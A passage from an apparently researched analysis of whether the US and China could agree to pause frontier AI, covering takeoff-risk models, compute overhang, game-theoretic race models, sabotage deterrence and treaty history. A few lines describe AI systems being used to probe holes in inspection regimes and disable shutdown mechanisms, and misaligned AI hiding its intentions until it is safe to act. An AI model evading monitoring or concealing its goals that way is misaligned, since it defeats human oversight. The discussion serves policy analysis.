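| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone, for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

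With the shorter takeoff, a joint pause of only 12 months leaves a 27% risk, hardly better than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mostly because it can last longer, whereas a leader that pauses alone has to restart after about a year or lose its lead.

In this table, the same pause removes less risk from a slower takeoff. Gan sets the risk of full-speed development at 75% in both columns and refits the model, so the second column does not show the benefit of slowing a given takeoff. With the 36-month takeoff, 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points of risk that remain after a three-year pause come from the follower, whose safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's does without a pause. If the agreement made the follower match the leader's safety research, the risk would fall to 1.5%. Gan treats 36 months as a slow case because the median forecasts he cites for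 this period range from 9 to 18 months.

The low figures depend on the generous assumptions that the leader moves its spare research compute into safety and that safety research is as productive as Gan assumed in the earlier pause example. More importantly, they also assume that the first country to build AI that surpasses top human experts ends the danger from the other country's programme, for example by intervening to stop it. Without that last assumption, the 24-month pause with an 18-month takeoff leaves a 79% risk instead of 6.7%. The pause then achieves very little unless the agreement also makes the follower's programme safe.

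The pauses with the lowest risk are also longer than the 18.9 months for which the agreement is worthwhile in Gan's main example. To reach the 2.3% risk, governments would need cheaper monitoring or some other way to keep both sides in the agreement.

### Dry tinder

Compute growth also means that a broken agreement could leave the world worse off than no agreement. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the chips that pile up during a pause to dry tinder. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the takeoff would therefore be about 25 times faster (5²), and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster (5⁴). A takeoff that would have lasted a year could be over in two weeks after a 2033 collapse, or in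 less than a day after a 2040 collapse.

Knowledge also accumulates, because companies have to publish algorithms, including those that regulators judge too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try, and each might fear that another was about to start and be tempted to go first.

How bad this is depends on the risk without an agreement. If someone already expects a fast takeoff that is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. But suppose the risk was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast takeoff. An agreement that let chips accumulate and then collapsed could raise the risk far above 10%.

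Plan A anticipates this problem. Kokotajlo proposes making the build-up reversible, so that if the deal fails, each side destroys the other's new data centres and the race resumes from roughly where it stopped. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily reach them. The chips in these data centres would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side.

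Davidson doubts that this would work. If a takeoff can finish within days, inspectors who need days to notice a breach are too slow. Meanwhile, the cheater could copy its models and algorithms to a safe place and have millions of expert-level AI systems look for holes in the inspection regime. It might also defend its data centres with troops or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism.

He worries most that if one side broke the deal, the other would choose not to act. If the United States broke it and China destroyed the American data centres, China could expect to lose its own. The chip factories and robots that could rebuild them would also have to be destroyed, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. China would also end up relatively weaker, going from about half as much compute as the United States to about a tenth, because only the older chips in storage would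 be left. Leaders might hesitate for a few days, which could be too long.

This threat, to wreck one's own economy in order to stop a race, is believable only if leaders remain convinced that racing would be fatal. The threat in Gan's model, to join the race, has the opposite weakness, because it is hard to believe if racing is almost certain to be fatal. An agreement might therefore need both threats, in case governments change their minds about the danger.

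Davidson suggests some fixes. AI companies everywhere could train their systems to refuse to attack the inspection regime, and countries could keep their armed forces away from their own data centres. He also raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheat's data centres without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. Friedman thinks vulnerable data centres would be unstable even with people in charge, because a government that feared losing them might strike first.

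Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, concedes part of the argument. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, he thinks building more data centres is wise only if rapid growth brings large benefits and both verification and the mutual threat of destruction are reliable. Davidson would instead start by banning new chips and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. That would leave much less compute to fuel rapid AI progress if the agreement failed. It would also stop the catch-up time from shrinking in Gan's model, where it shrinks only because compute keeps growing. But a secret project could steal better algorithms more easily than chips, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that reason in ways people can't read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall.

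### Why the deal could not last forever

*Introducing Plan A* gives three main reasons not to expect its proposed deal to be permanent. The biggest is political. Arms control treaties have tended to collapse within a few decades or sooner, and a deal between rivals over the most valuable technology in the world is unlikely to be an exception. Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis gives a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

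The next reason is hidden compute. The authors calculate that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. In one version of the story, China starts such a project in about 2030 and succeeds around 2044.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* asked why a secret project would take so long to build superintelligence, when the deal begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends mainly on compute. The secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the secret project has about 0.5% as much research compute. The AI Futures Project also expects better inspection methods, including lie detectors, to rule out a secret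 project of that size before 2040.

The estimate depends on the assumption that takeoff needs so much compute, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models casts some doubt on that. At the speed assumed for the MIRI draft, 500,000 H100s would need about six days to perform 10²⁶ operations, more than most of those models took. Reaching superintelligence would be much harder than matching those models, though, and would take many experiments. The worst case would be a new method that works on very little compute. A reply in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* defends the estimate's model by arguing that such breakthroughs have been rare. That is reasonable, but the model has to be right for more than ten years, and the secret project could read everyone else's published research.

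The third reason is that training keeps getting cheaper. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might train one. The post puts that point a few decades away. Governments could delay it, but preventing it completely might require very intrusive policing or a general economic slowdown.

Some readers of Plan A thought a much longer pause was possible. One proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines used in them, and guessed that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years even if the deal failed. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world without data centres, though it would give little advantage in a world full of them.

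### How long to aim for

An agreement should try to do most of its safety work in the first few years. If the 48% chance of failure within ten years were spread evenly, about 6% of such agreements would fail each year. An agreement would then have an 82% chance of lasting three years and a 27% chance of lasting twenty. If a plan produced nothing useful until its fifteenth year, the agreement would probably fail before then. In Gan's simulations, three years of well-used time removes most of the risk.

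If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, three years will not be enough, and ten may not be either. So the agreement should not end automatically on a fixed date. 80,000 Hours reports that Plan A would allow the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, though the goal is to finish within a decade or two. A fixed date does reduce the incentive to cheat near the end of a pause, because too little time remains for a cheat to catch up. An open-ended pause lacks that protection, so it needs stricter inspection every year.

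A sensible compromise would be an agreement intended to last about ten years, with reviews at least once a year. At each review, governments would extend the limits unless the evidence showed that it was safe to relax them, and would shorten the time inspectors had to detect and report a breach. Plan A estimates that hidden chips would stay harmless for roughly ten years, so continuing beyond that would require much greater confidence that no secret project existed.

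The agreement should also limit the number of chips from the start. Governments could relax that limit in the fifth year if inspections were working well. If they let the number of chips grow first and then found that inspections were unreliable, they would have to persuade the owners of the world's most valuable data centres to destroy them.

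## Would rival states and companies agree to slow down?

Even a perfectly verifiable agreement won't work if one side would rather race than sign it. A government's choice depends on how it values four outcomes: both sides pause, both race, it races alone, or it pauses alone.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between racing and pausing for two states trying to build superintelligence. A state that wins safely scores 1. Its rival scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser of a winner-takes-all contest scores zero. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused. Pausing here means a period of careful work while the contest continues, so a state that pauses can still win. But racing is faster, and in one of the paper's main settings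 a racing state has an 82% chance of beating an equally capable rival that pauses.

The table applies these formulas to two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest. Each entry is the average score a state can expect.

| The state | Its rival | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.78 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.29 |
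| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.38 |

When *C* is 1, a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does: it gets 0.57 instead of 0.50 if the rival pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.28, though pausing together would have given them 0.50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs in Gan's inspection example follow the same pattern. The two states will pause only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

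When *C* is 4, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In this trust game, a pause can last without penalties, but only if each state expects the other to keep to it. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it sees at least a 31% chance that its rival will. If *C* were 2, that threshold would be 79%. Inspections help mainly by reassuring each state that the other is pausing.

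When *C* is 12, a state does best by pausing whatever its rival does. Pausing alone cuts the risk only from 15% to about 12%, but the stakes are high enough that this reduction is worth more than a better chance of winning. For equal states, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game when *C* reaches 1.6, and pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does when *C* reaches 8.9.

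### How a lead changes the choice

Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. Subversion can arise only if one state is ahead. The leader expects to win anyway and pauses out of caution, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

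Two thresholds for each state separate these worlds. A state will join a rival's pause if

*C* ≥ (*W*/*d*) × (1 − e^(−*d*/*σ*)) × *L* − 1

and will pause even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *d*) × *W*/*d*) × (e^(*d*/*σ*) − 1) × *L* − 1

Here *d* is the 15% risk from racing, and *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 in the table above). *L* is the chance that the state loses if both states make the same choice, so a lead lowers *L* for the leader and raises it for the follower. The next table gives the smallest *C* at which each state pauses. The lead has no natural unit, but a lead of 0.15 would cancel the speed a follower gains by racing while the leader pauses.

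| Size of lead | Leader joins a pause | Follower joins a pause | Leader pauses alone | Follower pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

A lead can make a pause more or less likely, depending on *C*. If *C* is 5, equal states will pause only if they trust each other, but with a lead of 0.1 the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. If *C* is 2, equal states could still agree to pause, but with a lead of 0.1 the follower races, so the leader does too. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a race is hardest to avoid at a modest lead of about 0.13, where it is the only stable outcome until *C* reaches 3.1, although they describe racing as dominant when states are neck and neck.

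A smaller prize makes pausing easier. Cutting the prize, *W*, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling *σ* lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing improves a state's chances less when luck decides more of the outcome.

Roussel and colleagues assumed the 15% risk after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction is often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale, and in an older survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. But these estimates cover the overall danger from advanced AI, while the model's figure should cover only the danger that racing adds. The model also assumes that pausing is perfectly safe and ignores the downsides of delay, so two states that pause always do better than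 two that race.

The main unknown is how high governments think *C* is. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that this estimate is rising. It may well be, but none of this evidence shows how a government would weigh catastrophe against supremacy. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

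### When rivals can respond to each other

In that model each state chooses only once, whereas real rivals can watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits, but it can happen only once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research.

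If the hazard is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing cannot last, because each company would gain by slowing down even if the other did not. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do.

The two boundaries depend on *a*, the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability; *b*, the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows; and *g*, the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. Restraint becomes possible when the hazard reaches (1 − *g*) × (*a* − *b*), the extra profit growth each company gets when both race. Racing stops being stable above (1 − *g*) × *a*, the extra profit growth a company gets by racing against a rival that races anyway. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they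 fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies give up less by waiting for it.

In the middle range, the threat of a renewed race can persuade both companies to keep holding back. Secrecy weakens that threat, since a company that hides its newest models can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Restraint then lasts only if the rival would find out soon enough.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies in their model care only about their own profits, so they could keep racing when the hazard is low enough for them but far too high for everyone else.

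### Three companies and one prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the takeoff model described earlier to compare how fast three companies move when they race and when they follow a common rule. When they race, each puts half its compute into capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. The common rule that maximizes the companies' combined value cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute, which lengthens takeoff to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%.

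The difference comes from how much a month of delay must reduce risk before a company will wait. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which matches the companies' monthly discount rate. A racing company requires about 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the other two companies bear the rest, and this triples the requirement to 0.75 points. It requires the other 7.5 points because waiting makes a rival more likely to win the market.

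The share of the gap in risk that comes from competition for the prize depends on which change is made first. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap with the common rule. If each company first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because ignoring two thirds of the hazard makes every reward for speed, including the prize, three times as tempting.

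| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Prize's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize's share of the gap, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

If one company adopts the slow pace by itself, its rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points, to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, but it is still a lot for one company. However, on Gan's formulas, the company's own chance of winning the market falls from a third to about 1%, so few boards would approve the slow pace.

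Safety requirements that don't limit speed would also help less than expected. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, they would race harder and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race. Publishing all capability findings immediately would reduce the risk much more, because nobody could then get ahead. This supports the compulsory publication in Plan A, although the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

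Most of these numbers follow from assumptions. Gan takes the 75% risk and 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project, assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and then sets the strength of competition to whatever value produces that behaviour. The prize therefore accounts for everything the other two motives cannot explain, so its large share is partly a result of the method. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the racing risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed behaviour. The model also leaves out what companies earn while they wait. The finding that a common rule works better than one company's restraint is more believable than any particular percentage.

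### Why the leader and the follower want different deals

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader is quick to join a pause because the pause preserves its lead. A real agreement might not preserve that lead. Plan A, for example, would deliberately let other countries and companies catch up.

Suppose a deal enforced a tie, giving each state an even chance of winning safely. Take a lead of 0.1, which gives the leader a 73% chance of winning if both race, and let *C* be 4. The follower would accept the tie even if racing were perfectly safe, because the tie raises its chance of winning from 27% to 50%. The leader would accept only if it thought racing carried a risk above about 5%.

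By this logic, China should be keener on a deal than the United States, because it is behind. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably are not keen yet, because they do not take loss of control very seriously and believe that time favours them. He expects their interest to grow if they decide that the American advantage in compute will last, or if more incidents like the Hugging Face hack convince them that AI is dangerous. He guesses that the United States is less likely to end up wanting a deal, though he does not hold a strong opinion. Americans may worry more about losing control of AI, but being ahead makes it easy to believe that everything is fine.

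He gives American officials two reasons to make a deal even if AI is aligned. A race could leave a president or a company's chief executive in command of superintelligence and end American democracy, and a frightened rival might start a war to prevent that. These arguments are most persuasive to people who don't expect to be in command themselves.

Winning may also be worth less than talk of a race implies. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any technological advantage short-lived, which in the model means a lower *W*. They also doubt that a full race is under way, noting that there is less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and that the US has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They add that much of the lobbying about a Chinese race to superintelligence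 comes from technology companies with an interest in competitive policies. These points do not prove that the US or China would accept a pause.

Disagreement about the risk can block a deal even when both governments would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. In the earlier example of two equal states with *C* at 4, one state might put the risk from racing at 15% and the other at 5%, while the speed advantage from racing stays the same.

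| Outcome | Value to the worried state (15%) | Value to the sceptical state (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| It races alone | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| It pauses alone | −0.31 | 0.02 |

Both states would rather pause together than race together. But the sceptical state would do even better by racing alone, and the worried state knows this, so it races too. A treaty with reliable inspections could prevent this by removing the option of racing alone. Evidence that raised the sceptical state's estimate of the risk above about 8% could also prevent it, because that state would no longer want to cheat. Sharing research on the danger might therefore be as useful as better inspections, provided the sceptical state believes the research and does not dismiss it as a trick to slow its progress.

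A deal can also fail when both sides want it. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where smuggled chips are, so it could truthfully deny having a secret project and still be unable to prove that it has none. He favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

The leader could also slow down first. Kokotajlo now thinks that in his team's scenario, the United States should have started with domestic regulation and then invited China to match it. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow the Chinese ones that copy them. If he is right, the leader gives up less by moving first than the payoff tables imply, although it would still lose its lead if it slowed down alone for long.

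### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also hold each other back without an agreement, as in the sabotage scenario that Barnett and Scher rate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a version in which states would sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Barnett and Scher think this could become the default. They describe sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

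MAIM requires only that each government fear a rival that controls AI, even if neither fears AI itself. This is an advantage over restraint based on fear of catastrophe, because Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who cannot accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less rewarding. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, racing against a pausing rival was worth 0.57 and a joint pause 0.50. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with zero, a 13% chance of success is enough to make pausing the better choice. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war, which is the main objection to the idea.

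Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence because AI progress is gradual and hard to measure, while a missile launch is unmistakable. Rivals may therefore disagree about whether anyone has crossed a line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that deterrence by mutual sabotage also depends on rivals being able to detect and interrupt dangerous progress in time.

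The threat may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They accept that a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The threat would therefore be most credible when little time remained to carry it out.

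Wildeford and Delaney also question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Without that prospect, neither would have much reason to attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the most likely route to dominance is fully autonomous AI research, unlike today's AI-assisted research. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if such research sped up progress enough. The article adds that no major power would trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. This distrust is a good reason to expect threats, but it does not make them stable.

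MAIM also restrains governments only if their important decision-makers already believe in it, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out. A leader who did not realize that a large training run could provoke an attack might order the run in good faith. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the danger of escalation a serious drawback of deterrence, but note that an unrestrained race also increases that danger.

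A treaty could reduce the danger of misunderstanding by defining in advance what would provoke a response. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium whose members would, if necessary, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Several governments would back the threat, but if the United States or China violated the moratorium, enforcing it would still mean attacking a nuclear power.

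## How likely is coordination in time?

Coordination in time is possible but unlikely. Forecasts made in 2026 mostly give the United States and China a 5% to 25% chance of agreeing to limit frontier AI, depending on the wording and the deadline. The history of treaties suggests a similar or lower chance over the next two or three years, because leading powers have rarely accepted so quickly a new kind of limit on a technology they valued.

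The table below starts the clock at the first serious proposal, usually from a government, and stops it when the agreement took legal effect.

| Agreement | From proposal to force | Did anyone verify compliance? | Did the leading powers give up something they valued? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | Proposed in 1946, never adopted | Inspection was central to the plan | The US offered its monopoly on the bomb, once controls were working | Never began |
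| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 12 years (1958–1970) | Yes, in countries without nuclear weapons | No, five countries kept theirs | 56 years so far |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 7 years (1968–1975) | No | The US gave up weapons it thought had little use, and the Soviet Union cheated | 51 years so far |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 25 years (1972–1997) | Yes | Large stockpiles of declining military value | 29 years so far |
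| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 6 years (1983–1989) | Countries report on themselves, and scientists measure the atmosphere | A profitable industry that could switch products | Almost 38 years so far |
| New START on nuclear arsenals | Under 2 years (2009–2011) | Yes, until inspections stopped in 2020 | Some deployed warheads | 15 years |
| Iran nuclear deal | 9½ years (2006–2016) | Yes | Sanctions, while Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium | 28 months, until the US left |
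| Restraint on human cloning | 4 years for a European treaty (1997–2001), no global one | No | Very little | Almost 30 years so far |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 13 years to a decision to start drafting | Nothing to verify yet | No | Not in force |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. Counting the Chemical Weapons Convention from the American draft of 1984 instead of the Soviet draft of 1972 would shorten its timeline from 25 years to 13. Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol opened only 25 months before it took effect.

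The Baruch Plan is the closest historical match to a treaty on superintelligence. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishing violators. The plan would also have kept it behind the United States. Historians still disagree about how sincere either government was. The Soviet Union chose to catch up instead, and tested its own bomb in August 1949, 38 months after the proposal.

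The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided that problem by letting the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or more countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do, so the treaty probably achieved a lot. An AI version would let the United States and China keep frontier AI and stop everyone else from building it. That would reduce the number of developers but do nothing about the race between the two countries most likely to reach superintelligence.

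A treaty can last for decades without working. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for half a century, but it has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who confirmed in July 2023, 11 years after its final deadline, that its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared.

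*Introducing Plan A* cites New START, its predecessor START, and the Iran deal as reasons to doubt that an AI deal would last long. The two arms treaties held for a few decades, until Russia suspended New START in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and the treaty expired in 2026. The four treaties in the table that nearly every country joined are more encouraging, since all are still in force. But an AI deal would begin as a bargain between two rivals, as New START did, so the paper's comparison is probably the right one.

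### What made the fast agreements fast

The Montreal Protocol restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A small number of companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which gave the public an alarming picture of the damage. At first the protocol only called for halving consumption over about a decade, and governments tightened it as substitutes improved.

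The Montreal Protocol was unusually easy to agree on for another reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that, by the American government's own estimates, cutting CFCs would have been well worth it for the United States even if no other country had joined. This corresponds to the case in Roussel and colleagues' model of the AI race where a state does best by pausing whatever its rival does. Neither the United States nor China appears to believe it is in that position with AI.

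New START was quick because it renewed an older agreement, but AI has no earlier treaty to renew. The original START treaty took more than 12 years, from 1982 to 1994, to come into force, and New START reused many of its definitions and inspection methods.

The Iran deal took much longer, but it contains a better precedent for Plan A. In November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze the most worrying parts of its programme in return for limited sanctions relief. The freeze took effect two months later, two years before the full agreement did, so Iran's programme mostly stood still while diplomats negotiated the permanent terms. Plan A would also start with a freeze and settle the permanent terms later. However, international inspectors already knew Iran's declared nuclear sites well, and nobody yet knows the world's AI data centres as well as that.

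A crisis can also speed up coordination. Governments had discussed a ban on nuclear tests since 1954 without reaching an agreement. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they agreed on a partial ban, which took effect within a year of the crisis. It helped that negotiators already understood the options and that the terms allowed both superpowers to keep testing underground.

How much of this applies to AI?

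- Few producers: this holds for now, for both advanced chips and frontier models, but it will hold less well as training gets cheaper.
- Cheap substitutes: this holds only in part. Existing AI could provide much of what people want from better AI, and according to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo expects that even a freeze at today's capabilities would bring changes on the scale of the internet over 20 years. But a government that wants superintelligence for a military advantage has no substitute for it.
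- Visible harm: this is the weakest match. The Hugging Face hack was public and alarming, but not catastrophic. Kokotajlo warns that a capable, misaligned system might hide its intentions until it no longer needs to, in which case the clearest evidence would arrive too late.

Human cloning suggests that restraint is easy to maintain when few people want the technology. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned reproductive cloning, though the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. No one has produced a confirmed cloned baby. But a country that refrains from cloning people gives up no military power and hardly any income, so this restraint is weak evidence of what governments would do with AI.

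### Thirteen years to start drafting

The autonomous weapons talks are the most recent attempt to agree on limits to military AI. These weapons select and attack targets without needing human approval, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, although not all of them use AI. Governments have been discussing them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines and blinding lasers.

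The convention held its latest review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Conditions for an agreement were fairly good. A group of government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement. In October, 163 states had backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of the year.

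The talks ran through the night and ended on 21 November with much less. The experts now have two years to develop an agreement and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" in the experts' instructions. If the experts keep to their schedule, they will have a text 15 years after the discussions began, and countries will still have to adopt and ratify it.

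The immediate obstacle was the convention's consensus rule, which lets any one of its 128 members block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on states that exploited this rule. A deal between the United States and China would need only those two countries to agree, so the talks look like a poor guide to its chances.

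But the objections came from the powers that matter most, so excluding the other 125 countries would not have produced a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays a report that Russia deliberately dragged out the negotiations.

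Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty without the objectors. Canada did this with landmines in October 1996, when it invited willing countries to negotiate outside the convention. The resulting ban took effect 29 months later, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban was still worthwhile because every country that stops laying landmines protects its own civilians. But an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the danger.

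### The cases missing from the list

Any list of famous treaties is a biased sample because it leaves out many failed proposals that people have forgotten. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, but formal negotiations have never got under way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

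It also leaves out quiet successes. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies have held back from a technology, partly because a technology nobody pursued leaves less evidence. If he is right, the common view that humanity always builds whatever it can is partly an illusion. But in many cases of restraint, countries separately decided that a technology was not worth having. Those cases are less relevant if governments believe superintelligence is the most valuable thing anyone could build.

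The most encouraging omitted precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty. In November 1921 the American secretary of state surprised a conference by offering to scrap a large part of his country's fleet if Britain and Japan did the same. The three countries signed within three months, and the treaty took effect in August 1923. Their navies gave up dozens of built or half-built battleships, the most prestigious weapons of their time. The treaty worked partly because the naval arms race was ruinously expensive and nobody could hide a battleship. It lasted only until the end of 1936, after Japan withdrew.

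A rough calculation shows how much these omissions matter. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *s* is the number of past successes and *n* the number of past attempts. Count a success as a new kind of limit that the leading powers accepted within three years of the first serious proposal. Leaving out New START, which was a renewal, the table has eight cases and no successes, which gives 10%. Adding the Washington treaty raises this to 18%. Adding the two failed nuclear treaties as well brings it down to 15%, and if another 40 proposals died without anyone noticing, the answer is 4%.

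The history therefore supports almost any figure from a few per cent to nearly 20%, depending on which cases you count, and rules out confidence in either direction. Three years is roughly the right window, because MIRI's draft treaty dates from November 2025, about 37 months before the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. Counting from a nonprofit's draft is generous, though, because most of the proposals in the table came from governments.

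### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can consider things that precedents don't reflect, such as how fast AI is improving and who is in power. The largest group to answer a directly relevant question did so on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. As of June 2026, these 144 people gave a 9% chance that the US and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. On the same site, 111 people gave a 23% chance, more than twice as high, that the American government would take control of an AI company or project by then.

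Older questions show how much wording can affect forecasts. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the United States and China will sign such a treaty. In January 2025, its 19 forecasters gave a 35% chance by 2030 and 71% by 2040. That July, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) stood at 19% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In August, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed 16% by 2030 from 22 forecasters.

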